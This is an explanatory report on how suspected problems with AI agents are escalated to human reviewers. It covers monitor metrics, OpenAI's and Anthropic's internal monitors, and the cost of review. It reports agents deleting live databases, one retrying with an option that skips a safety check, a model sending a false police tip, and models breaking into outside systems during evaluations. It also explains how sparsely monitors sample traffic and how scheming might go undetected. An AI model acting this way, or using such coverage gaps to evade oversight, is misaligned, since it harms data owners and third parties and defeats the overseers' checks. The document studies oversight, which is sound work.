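# Escalation to humans in AI oversight

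## What escalation is

In AI oversight, escalation means handing a suspected problem to a person with the authority to decide what happens next. Companies use it mainly for AI agents, which are systems built on language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands, for example to edit files, send messages or change databases. People can't approve every command an agent issues, and few companies would want all of them to run unwatched. Companies therefore usually have an automated monitor that watches the agent, allows most actions and sends a small number to a human.

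### One deletion, stage by stage

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of customer data at PocketOS, a small company that makes rental-management software. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had misread a routine task. It removed the database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion took nine seconds and the resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin described a similar case, in which an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a declared freeze on all changes, as Fortune (2025) reported.

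Suppose a monitor had checked the PocketOS agent's commands before they reached the cloud provider. It would have had to *detect* the delete command and flag it before it ran. Something, usually a written rule, would then *select* the flag for human review, since many flags need only an automatic block or a log entry. The system would *route* the case to an on-duty reviewer who knows the database, with a case file containing the command, the user's task, the options and a deadline. The reviewer would *judge* whether anyone had asked for the deletion, and *intervene* by cancelling the command, or by cutting off the agent's access if the problem looked wider. This takes minutes, and the agent would have to *wait safely* throughout, in a state where it could do little further harm. Afterwards, somebody would have to *learn* from the case, for example by giving coding agents credentials that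 cannot delete live data.

If one stage of escalation fails, the work done at the others is wasted. For example, flagging a problem within the first second doesn't help a company if its reviewer is asleep and the agent keeps running.

### What it is not

Several other safeguards look like escalation from a distance. Most of them lack the suspected problem, the person or the authority.

A log entry records an event, such as an agent sending a delete command, without notifying anyone, and it may never be read. An alert interrupts someone, and Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on running large online services, describes paging an employee as an expensive use of that employee's time. But an alert has done its job once the phone buzzes, even if nobody has to decide anything.

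Unlike escalation, a refusal needs no human decision. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses both. In its auto mode, a classifier (a second model that labels proposed actions "allow" or "block") checks the riskier commands before they run. When the classifier refuses a command, the agent receives the denial with an instruction to find a safer path, and it can continue without human input. The software escalates only after three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, when it stops the agent and turns to the user, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If the agent is running without a user interface, the software ends the process instead, because there is nobody to ask.

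Routine approval involves a person, but the request isn't prompted by suspicion. Claude Code's older default was to ask the user before running any command or changing any file, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. The distinction is less clear when the approval rule is narrow. A report on managing the risks of agents by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cites Singapore's guidance, which names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries that the user has set. Only outlier behaviour is a suspicion about the particular case. Still, a company that sends every production deletion to a person has decided in advance to treat all such deletions as suspicious, and it seems fair to call that escalation.

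An audit starts from a sample or a time period. An auditor who reviews 200 of last month's sessions is looking for problems that nobody has suspected yet, and may escalate a problem after finding it.

An agent may also ask its user a question, such as which of two databases to clean up. This can prevent a disaster, but it is a request for clarification, and the agent controls when it happens. In the design described in *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), such a request first goes to an orchestrator, which coordinates the agents and decides whether to escalate the request to a human. Relying on questions is risky because an agent that has misread its task, like the one at PocketOS, may detect no uncertainty and so not ask. The European Data Protection Supervisor points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on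 if its designers gave it no explicit mechanism for handing over to a human.

### An alert nobody owns, and an approver who cannot say no

Before the stock market opened on 1 August 2012, an internal system at the American broker Knight Capital sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the firm's order router and identified an error in it. Nobody acted on them. In the first 45 minutes of trading, the router sent more than 4 million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC (2013), the US markets regulator.

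Those emails reached people with useful information in time, although Knight had not designed them as alerts. They were not escalation by the definition used here, because escalation makes somebody responsible for a problem, and these emails went to a group in which no particular person had to respond. The SEC also faulted Knight for lacking adequate written procedures to guide its employees' responses to serious incidents, so even a reader who understood the emails might not have known what to do.

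In the opposite failure, a named reviewer receives the case and has a button to override the system, but has little practical freedom to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Client advisers had formal authority to override it, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which organisations include a human to check a box but do not build the system to respect that human's judgement.

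Draft guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, counts human involvement in automated decisions about people as meaningful only if the reviewer has the discretion and authority to alter the decision and is involved while there is still time to change it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists more concrete powers for people overseeing AI agents: stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, revoking the agent's access to tools and rolling back staged actions. A Polish adviser whose manager had banned overrides had no such authority, so the adviser's approval was only a formality. Where a manager only discouraged overrides, whether advisers had real authority depends on what happened to those who made them anyway. It is useful to ask of any approval button what happens to the action, and to the reviewer, when the reviewer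 says no.

### Its place within human oversight

Escalation is part of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

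Knight's emails do not meet the "deliberate" part of that definition. For oversight to be deliberate, somebody has to assign the role, train the person who fills it and give them a place in the organisation. Assigning the role to two people can be as bad as assigning it to no one. Gaube and colleagues applied their own template to a hiring process and found two formally designated overseers, with a risk that responsibility would become diffused between them.

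The definition includes "escalating a decision" as one kind of intervention, alongside correcting an output or halting a process. Under that definition, a human overseer escalates the decision. In the deployments this report covers, a monitor often starts the escalation, and the first human involved receives the case.

Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight, which differ in what people watch and what they can change. In a case like the PocketOS deletion they would look like this:

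| Layer | What people do | In the deletion case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | Halt, change or override single outputs before harm occurs | A reviewer cancels the delete command |
| Systemic | Recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system, often from aggregate data | An engineer notices repeated attempts and removes delete rights from all agents |
| Compliance | Enforce regulations and contracts | A compliance officer requires the company to keep backups that agents cannot reach |

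Cases can move between layers. A reviewer who cancels the same kind of command every day cannot fix the cause from the real-time layer, and should be able to pass the problem to somebody who can.

The same framework describes three senses in which oversight can be effective, each more demanding than the last. *Handover* means that a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, so that person must know what is going on. *Error detection* means spotting inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it. *Synergy* means that people intervene on bad outputs and leave good ones unchanged, well enough that human and machine together outperform either alone. A reviewer who cancels every deletion would catch the PocketOS error but fall short of synergy, because they would also block legitimate deletions.

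All this organises the problem but does not yet show that organising it this way reduces harm. The authors tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis to see whether it was feasible and useful, but they did not count accidents.

### Before the action, or after it

Blocking review must finish before an action can run, while after-the-fact review takes place once the action has run. If a reviewer needs four minutes per case, blocking review delays every harmless deletion it holds by four minutes. After-the-fact review causes no delay, but the reviewer reaches a verdict on a nine-second deletion at least four minutes after the data is gone.

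Some arrangements only appear to be blocking review. If the agent keeps working while its case is pending, later steps may already depend on the disputed one by the time a reviewer rejects it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this problem in software work. If a checkpoint comes after an irreversible step, the reviewer can only document what happened. A designer therefore has to decide what pauses: the single action, the agent's whole run, or every agent working on the same code.

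After-the-fact review makes sense where people can undo the action. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without any check, since version control keeps the old copies and a developer can review the changes later. Such review makes much less sense as the only safeguard. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and testing before release cannot cover every sequence of actions an agent might take, so someone has to assess the work as the agent does it.

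Terms vary between papers, which can cause confusion. Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for what happens before or during operation, and "oversight" for governance and review after the event. They would call a blocked deletion control, while Gaube and colleagues would call it real-time oversight. Both groups distinguish cases where the person can still change the outcome from cases where they can't.

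### Measuring detection

Five numbers describe most of what a monitor does. Take an invented company whose coding agents perform 10,000 actions a day.

- The monitor sees 9,000 of them, so its coverage is 90%.
- Those 9,000 include 20 harmful actions. The monitor flags 16 and lets 4 through: a miss rate of 20%.
- It also flags 48 of the 8,980 harmless actions, a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%.
- That makes 64 flags, of which 16 are real problems. Precision is 25%.

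The fifth number is recall, the share of real problems that the monitor catches (here 80%). It equals one minus the miss rate. Engineers use recall and precision together to judge alerts of all kinds, as in Google's *Alerting on SLOs*.

Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 449 to 1 in this example, so three flags in four are wrong even with a false-alarm rate of only half a percent. These false alarms waste reviewers' time and also make them read less carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) starts from the contrast between a reviewer who gets five cases a day and one who gets five hundred, who will read each case less carefully.

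The miss rate can also mislead, because it covers only the actions the monitor checked. If the other 1,000 actions included 5 harmful ones, then 9 of 25 harmful actions got through and the true miss rate is 36%. Anthropic's engineers ran into this problem. Many users had set blanket permissions that let the agent run any script without asking, so the classifier would never have checked the commands that could do the most damage. Auto mode therefore suspends those permissions.

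Figures for that classifier show the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Its first stage is a quick filter instructed to err towards blocking. The filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own staff, and it missed 6.6% of a separate set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. A second, slower stage re-examines whatever the filter flags. With both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4%, or 40 needless interruptions per 10,000 harmless actions instead of 850, but misses rose to 17%. The 17% is rough because it comes from only 52 cases, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

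All of these rates assume that somebody knows which actions were harmful, but people disagree about that. The reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* reached only moderate agreement about the risk of 125 hand-labelled agent actions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement). Quoting a miss rate to a decimal place therefore overstates how precisely it is known.

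### Why aviation, finance and security operations

Aviation, finance and computer security have handed problems from machines to people for decades, and have investigated their failures in public. In aviation, pilots may have only seconds to take over when automation misbehaves. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, they struggled to override a system that pushed the nose down. In finance, automated systems can do enormous damage before anyone reads an emailed warning. Security teams receive streams of alerts, most of which are false alarms.

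The comparison is imperfect in two ways. First, AI agents take far more actions than a flight crew or a security analyst handles, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that humans cannot approve each action as agents' chains of action grow longer. Second, a thousand actions by an agent may all be different, unlike the orders in Knight's trading failure. Trading systems match agents in volume, but Knight's 4 million orders repeated one error, which a single rule comparing orders sent with orders received could have caught.

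The other difference is that an agent may look for another route after something stops it. In one incident that Anthropic logged, a deployment command failed a safety check and the agent retried with an option that skips the check. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier denied that and prompted the user for next steps. If a reviewer rejects a deletion, the agent still has the task that led to it and may try a different command.

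## What gets detected, and how soon

Reviewers can only judge the cases that reach them, so every later stage of escalation depends on how many problems are detected (coverage) and how long after an action a person learns of it (delay). Delay limits what people can still do about a problem.

An accurate monitor can still leave people uninformed if it checks too little of the activity. Suppose a monitor misses only 5% of the harmful actions it checks but covers a tenth of all activity. If harmful actions are spread evenly across that activity, people will hear about 9.5% of them (0.10 × 0.95). With a monitor that misses 40% but covers 95% of the activity, they will hear about 57%. Assuming an even spread is probably too optimistic, because the activity a company fails to monitor is often unusual in other ways, such as running in a one-off setup or under a contractor's account.

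A company can respond to a problem quickly but be slow to detect it. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors were using models they weren't authorized to use. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors' route in had by then been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Better detection could have closed that route weeks earlier, saving far more time than a faster response would have.

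### OpenAI's monitor of coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that watches the coding agents its own staff use. The process runs as follows:

1. An agent works through a session, and OpenAI records everything it saw and did, including its commands and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts).
2. A second model reads the whole record. At the time of the announcement this was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models. OpenAI also runs other monitors over the same sessions, including older models, which gives some protection if a model is a poor judge of its own kind.
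3. The monitor assigns a severity level to anything that looks like misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the user or the company wanted.
4. The more severe cases go to human reviewers within about 30 minutes of completion.

Coverage is 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The missing fraction comes mainly from bespoke or local setups.

IT Brief UK reports that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions over five months. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims in an organised way. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level. Many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system, and they went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. The monitor mostly found agents that were too eager to get past restrictions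 to finish a user's task.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team could read with some care. If the total was 20 million sessions, the monitor raised a moderate alert on one in 20,000, and the 0.1% it didn't cover was about 20,000 sessions. That gap is small by industry standards, but the uncovered sessions are not a random sample, because someone who builds a custom setup may well be doing something unusual with it.

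The system reviews sessions after the fact. If the 30-minute delay is counted from the end of a session, a human might not see a mistake made in the first minute of a six-hour session until six and a half hours later. The PocketOS agent did its damage in nine seconds. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a shorter delay would make the system more useful for security and could eventually allow checks before actions run.

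The 99.9% figure also applies only to coding agents, and only to what a monitor sees. People can notice a problem and still fail to pass it on. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, an internal team at OpenAI noticed models communicating without authorisation as early as late May 2026, but nobody escalated the significance of what the team had seen. The company had several weeks' notice that something was wrong, but did not use it before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July.

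### What employees' reports reveal about misses

OpenAI also compared its monitor's flags with staff reports. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported through internal channels, as well as further incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. This is decent evidence that the monitor can detect the kinds of problems people report, and that relying on those reports alone would have missed some problems.

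Comparing a monitor's catches with employees' reports gives little evidence about its miss rate unless we know how many reports there were. To estimate a miss rate, a company needs a set of real problems that it found some other way, and then has to count how many the monitor also caught. Employees' reports can provide such a set, but it may be too small. If employees reported *n* problems and the monitor caught all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence. That upper bound is 45% with 5 reports, about 10% with 30, and 1% with 300.

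Even 300 reports would leave a problem, because the formula assumes that reported cases are typical of all cases. Employees report what they notice, such as a missing file or an agent that ignores an instruction, and a monitor will tend to catch those cases too. If an agent quietly wrote a slightly weaker test than the user asked for, both the employee and the monitor might miss it, and the comparison would still show perfect detection.

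The absence of alerts at the top severity level has the same weakness. A scheming model would try to hide what it was doing, so no alerts could mean that there was no scheming or that the monitor cannot recognise it. OpenAI's researchers think the first is more likely because current models seem unable to control their written reasoning well enough to keep a plan out of it. That argument is reasonable for now, but it doesn't measure how well the monitor detects scheming.

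Planting known bad sessions and counting how many the monitor flags would measure detection more directly. Some of the 1,000 moderate alerts came from tests like this, but the useful number is how many planted sessions raised no alert.

### Anthropic's offline monitors

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page assessment of the dangers its models pose, on 14 August 2026. Part of it describes two "offline" monitors, which read logs of the company's internal AI use after the fact. One reads only the model's responses, and the other also reads the prompts. How much they read depends heavily on the kind of activity, as a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), sets out:

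| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share it samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Response only | All |
| Responses with extended reasoning that show signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
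| Everything else | Prompt and response | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 sessions a week for Anthropic's researchers to read. OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts over five months average about 46 a week, so a similar number of cases reached people at both companies despite very different coverage. The two companies set their thresholds differently, and the OpenAI figure includes many tests. Even so, a steady number of cases is not evidence that a monitor covers most of what happens.

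How much do the low rates matter? It depends on how often the agent repeats itself. If a monitor samples each call independently at rate *s*, and an agent makes *k* calls that would look suspicious, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. At a rate of 25%, ten suspicious calls give a 94% chance. At 0.2%, ten calls give only 2%, a hundred give 18%, and the agent has to make about 350 before the chance passes one half. A single destructive command has a chance of 1 in 500. (If the monitor samples whole sessions instead of calls, repetition within a session doesn't help at all.)

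Anthropic's case that its risk is low relies on the argument, as the blogger thezvi (2026) paraphrases it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that a model would have to think about a harmful plan so much to succeed once that the company would catch it at least once. The arithmetic supports this for long campaigns on well-sampled traffic. But thezvi objects that Anthropic had already failed a test of this kind. Its models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 evaluation runs and broke into real systems in some of them, and the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. According to the security blog, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all took place on the traffic that the company sampled at 0.2%.

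This objection seems right to me about evaluations, and Anthropic largely concedes it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes its earlier work on monitoring its internal agents and admits that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

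A staff member from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent three weeks in February and March deliberately attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. This part of Anthropic's evidence is better than a comparison with employee reports because the attacker was looking for failures that ordinary use would never reveal, though neither method produces a miss rate.

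### Activity that no monitor saw

Even a 0.02% sample is better than nothing, and in two cases Anthropic had nothing.

In the first incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use, and its offline monitors did not cover it. The agent started several sub-agents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to the security blog's account of the Risk Report, people found out only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but the gap in coverage left it with no warning and no record to confirm this. Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, although offline monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive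 clusters.

The second gap was far larger. Anthropic pays outside vendors to supply people who talk with its models and give feedback on the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on any of these conversations. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that the vendors had vetted these people, but that many vendors had no screening that would stop even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

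The cause was a single setting, meant for internal use only, that turned off both blocking and logging. If it had turned off only blocking, the classifiers would have kept recording flags, and someone might have wondered why flagged conversations were continuing. Instead, reviewers saw no flags, just as they would have if all 50,000 contractors had behaved well. A company can guard against this by regularly sending a harmless test message that should trigger a flag, and alerting someone when no flag arrives.

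Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it later ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every human turn from the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes.

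That is reassuring up to a point, but staff read only 92 transcripts out of an enormous number, so the conclusion depends on Sonnet 5's miss rate on this material. Anthropic adds that most of the conversations were short, and that meaningful help with a weapon would take weeks of sustained work. I find that argument fairly persuasive about the outcome, but it doesn't make the coverage figures more reliable. Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February 2026, had not counted the vendor platforms as a possible source of risk, so any percentage calculated then would have left 133 million exchanges out of the denominator. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low, and writes that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

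### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which collects tips for the Philadelphia police. The model filled in the site's form and said it might have information about an unsolved murder listed there, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

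*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months (at least 62 days) after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was sent, and the case became public on 9 October. The police complained that they had been left uninformed for months, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026).

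The tip did little damage. The police later found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Anthropic had no part in stopping it. A reviewer at the company could have kept the form from being sent on 18 July, or someone could have phoned the police the next morning to withdraw the tip before a detective read it. By October, if the site had passed the tip on, detectives might already have spent days on a false lead, and a call from Anthropic could only have explained the mistake.

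This case is harder for a monitor to catch than a deleted database. Agents routinely submit web forms, so a monitor that looks for hacking or sabotage would probably have passed this one. The submission was harmful because it went to the police. To catch it, a monitor would have needed information showing that the page belonged to them and that the task was only an exercise.

Anthropic could still act on future cases despite late detection. It cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, groups the unintended actions Anthropic had found into four kinds, one of which is submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases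 it has identified so far minimal, and has notified the government agencies involved.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

A company that learns of one incident usually wants to know whether there were others. Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows how hard that is to find out.

In July 2026 Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems and disclosed them on 30 July. To save time, it had let an AI agent search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff came across the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. These details come from an alignment assessment by Anthropic (2026).

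The company then ran a much broader search, covering about 481 million transcripts. The first stage checked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. People could not have reviewed that many, since at four minutes each they would take one person about 300 working years.

The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is a good sign, but by the formula above, it is compatible with a miss rate of just over 50%. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. And because the first stage selected for internet access, the search could not have found an agent that did its damage inside the company's network, like the one that deleted the jobs.

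### What a person can still do

Detection can happen before an action, during a session or afterwards, and most companies will want all three. Anthropic's (2026) page on its Responsible Scaling Policy still includes a plan from October 2024 that distinguishes three kinds of detection: fast classifiers that filter a conversation as it happens, slower monitors that can examine it more deeply because no user is waiting for them, and detection after the event.

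**Before the action**, a person can prevent the harm. They can cancel a deletion or leave a form unsent, and nobody outside the company needs to know. But the monitor must decide quickly and on little evidence, because it sees one proposed step and not its result. After the July disclosures, Anthropic added such a monitor to its evaluations, a classifier that blocks an attempted escape and alerts a human.

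When a problem is detected **during a session**, some harm may already have happened, but a person can stop the rest. This matters more as agents' sessions get longer. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it. A reviewer who saw the first version go up could have ended the run and asked the site to take the package down. A half-hour delay in review would have been short enough for that, provided it was counted from each action and not from the end of the session.

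**Afterwards**, a person can restore a backup if one exists, warn the organisations affected and look for similar cases. They also have time to think, which can change their judgment of what happened. On 30 July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept stating that it was in a simulation. After several more weeks of analysis, it concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased and its conduct reckless, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims so early.

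Anthropic also tested its current monitors on the three incidents it has studied in depth. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. The new offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning, would have caught two but missed the most serious, because they accepted Mythos 5's statements that nothing around it was real. These results are weak evidence about live monitors in general, because Anthropic built the new ones with these incidents in mind and tested them on only three cases. They are still some evidence that a slower monitor with more to read does not always judge better.

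Some problems can be detected only afterwards, even with good live monitors. A hacking campaign, for example, can consist of many requests that each look harmless. According to the security blog, Anthropic has caught several attacks from compromised customer accounts only by looking across many requests over time, which is partly why it is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models. The retention period limits how late a problem can be detected. Anthropic took more than 60 days to find the Philadelphia tip. If a customer's agent had sent it under a 30-day rule, the record would have been deleted before anyone looked.

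## Deciding which detections need a person

Once a monitor has flagged an action, the system can allow it, block it, or escalate it to a person. Systems commonly choose by using two cut-offs on the monitor's risk score. They allow actions that score below the lower cut-off, block those above the upper one, and send everything in between to a reviewer. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes the same arrangement for a classifier that can answer yes, answer no, or pass the case on. Banks use slightly different choices. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), an analyst who receives an alert about possible money laundering can close it, keep monitoring, or open a case. Continued monitoring is a form of allowing, because the activity goes ahead.

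The right cut-offs depend on how rare harm is and on what each kind of mistake costs.

### Nine real problems in 1,009 flags

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a quarter of the rate Anthropic reported for Claude Code's two-stage classifier. The monitor flags 9 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged actions that are harmful, is about 0.9%.

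At five minutes each, those flags take 84 hours a day to review, so the company needs ten or eleven people working on them full-time. They spend more than nine hours reviewing flags for each real problem that reaches them, and they never see the tenth harmful action.

A monitor that caught all 10 harmful actions would add only one flag to this pile. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would shrink the pile to 109 flags, or about nine hours of work. When harm is this rare, the false-alarm rate determines almost all of the reviewers' workload.

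### Sixteen million bank alerts

American banks have worked with low-precision alerts for years. Their software flags possible money laundering, analysts review the alerts, and the bank files a suspicious activity report with the government when an alert still seems suspicious. According to the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, 19 large banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 reports, so about 4% of alerts led to a report. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports drew a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Multiplying the two rates suggests that roughly one alert in 600 led to an inquiry, although this estimate is crude because the second rate is a median across banks.

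The institute is an industry group that considers the current rules outdated, so it has a reason to publicise low numbers. A report that prompts no follow-up inquiry may still be useful later. The ABA Banking Journal reports that, over two years, more than 87% of the investigations that the US tax authority's criminal arm recommended for prosecution had a related bank filing, though these filings include routine reports of currency transactions. Nobody has good figures on how many alerts pointed to a crime. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, has recommended that the Justice Department work with other agencies on a way to produce government-wide data on how investigations end.

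The banks put their spending on this kind of compliance at about $2.4 billion, or $150 per alert if alerts account for all of it. The cost per alert varies widely. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* reports a survey by the same institute in which completing one suspicious activity report took 21.41 hours on average, ten times the government's estimate. An AI company that budgets five minutes per flag should expect the real problems to take far longer.

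### What a review is worth

Low precision doesn't by itself make review a waste of time. Whether to escalate a case depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the action is harmful
- *r*, the chance that the reviewer catches it if it is
- *L*, the loss if a harmful action runs
- *c*, the cost of the review
- *f*, the chance that the reviewer wrongly stops a harmless action
- *B*, the cost of wrongly stopping one

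Allowing the action costs *p* × *L* on average. Escalating it costs *c* for the review, plus *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* for harm that the reviewer lets through, plus (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* for harmless work that the reviewer stops. If we set the cost of allowing against the cost of escalating and subtract *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* from both sides, escalation is cheaper when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

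The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average, and the right side is what the review costs, including its mistakes.

This example uses *L* = $100,000 and *c* = $10, the cost of five minutes of a reviewer's time at $120 an hour. It assumes for now that reviewers never stop harmless work (*f* = 0). If the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, escalation is worth its cost when *p* exceeds 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,000. If the reviewer catches only 20%, the threshold rises to 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

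The average flag in the example above has a *p* of about 0.009, which is 80 times the lower threshold. Reviewing all 1,009 flags costs about $10,000 a day, and a reviewer with *r* = 0.9 prevents about $810,000 of losses. Only one in a million of the actions that the monitor didn't flag is harmful, so a $10 review of one of them would prevent nine cents of loss on average.

Setting *f* to zero overstates the reviewer's accuracy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. This is equivalent to *f* rising from 0.17 to 0.28. If a reviewer of AI agents made mistakes at those rates, and each wrongly stopped action cost $500, the threshold for a 90% reviewer would be about 0.0011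 in the early morning and 0.0017 in the late morning, roughly 10 and 15 times the figure for *f* = 0. In this example, the reviewer's needless interventions cost far more than the reviewer's time.

Other researchers have derived simpler versions of this rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that an agent with accurate confidence should escalate when its probability of being right falls below 1 − *c*/*L*. This is the rule above if the reviewer is always right. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies a similar threshold to content moderation. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior AI agent can hand its whole task to a senior one, and the threshold depends on the senior's reliability. If the senior is right 90% of the time, a junior with a 95% chance of being right should finish the task itself, even if asking uses no resources.

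### When blocking is cheaper

Blocking needs no reviewer and costs (1 − *p*) × *B*, provided that the block really prevents the harm. Escalation beats blocking when

*c* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* < (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *B*

Together the two inequalities give both cut-offs. The table keeps *L* at $100,000, *c* at $10 and *f* at zero.

| Reviewer catches | Wrongful block costs | Allow when *p* is below | Block when *p* is above |
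| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | $500 | 0.00011 | 0.047 |
| 20% | $500 | 0.0005 | 0.006 |
| 90% | $20 | 0.00011 | 0.001 |
| 20% | $20 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

In the last row, the two cut-offs meet, so no case should go to a person. The reviewer catches too little and a wrongful block costs too little to justify a $10 review.

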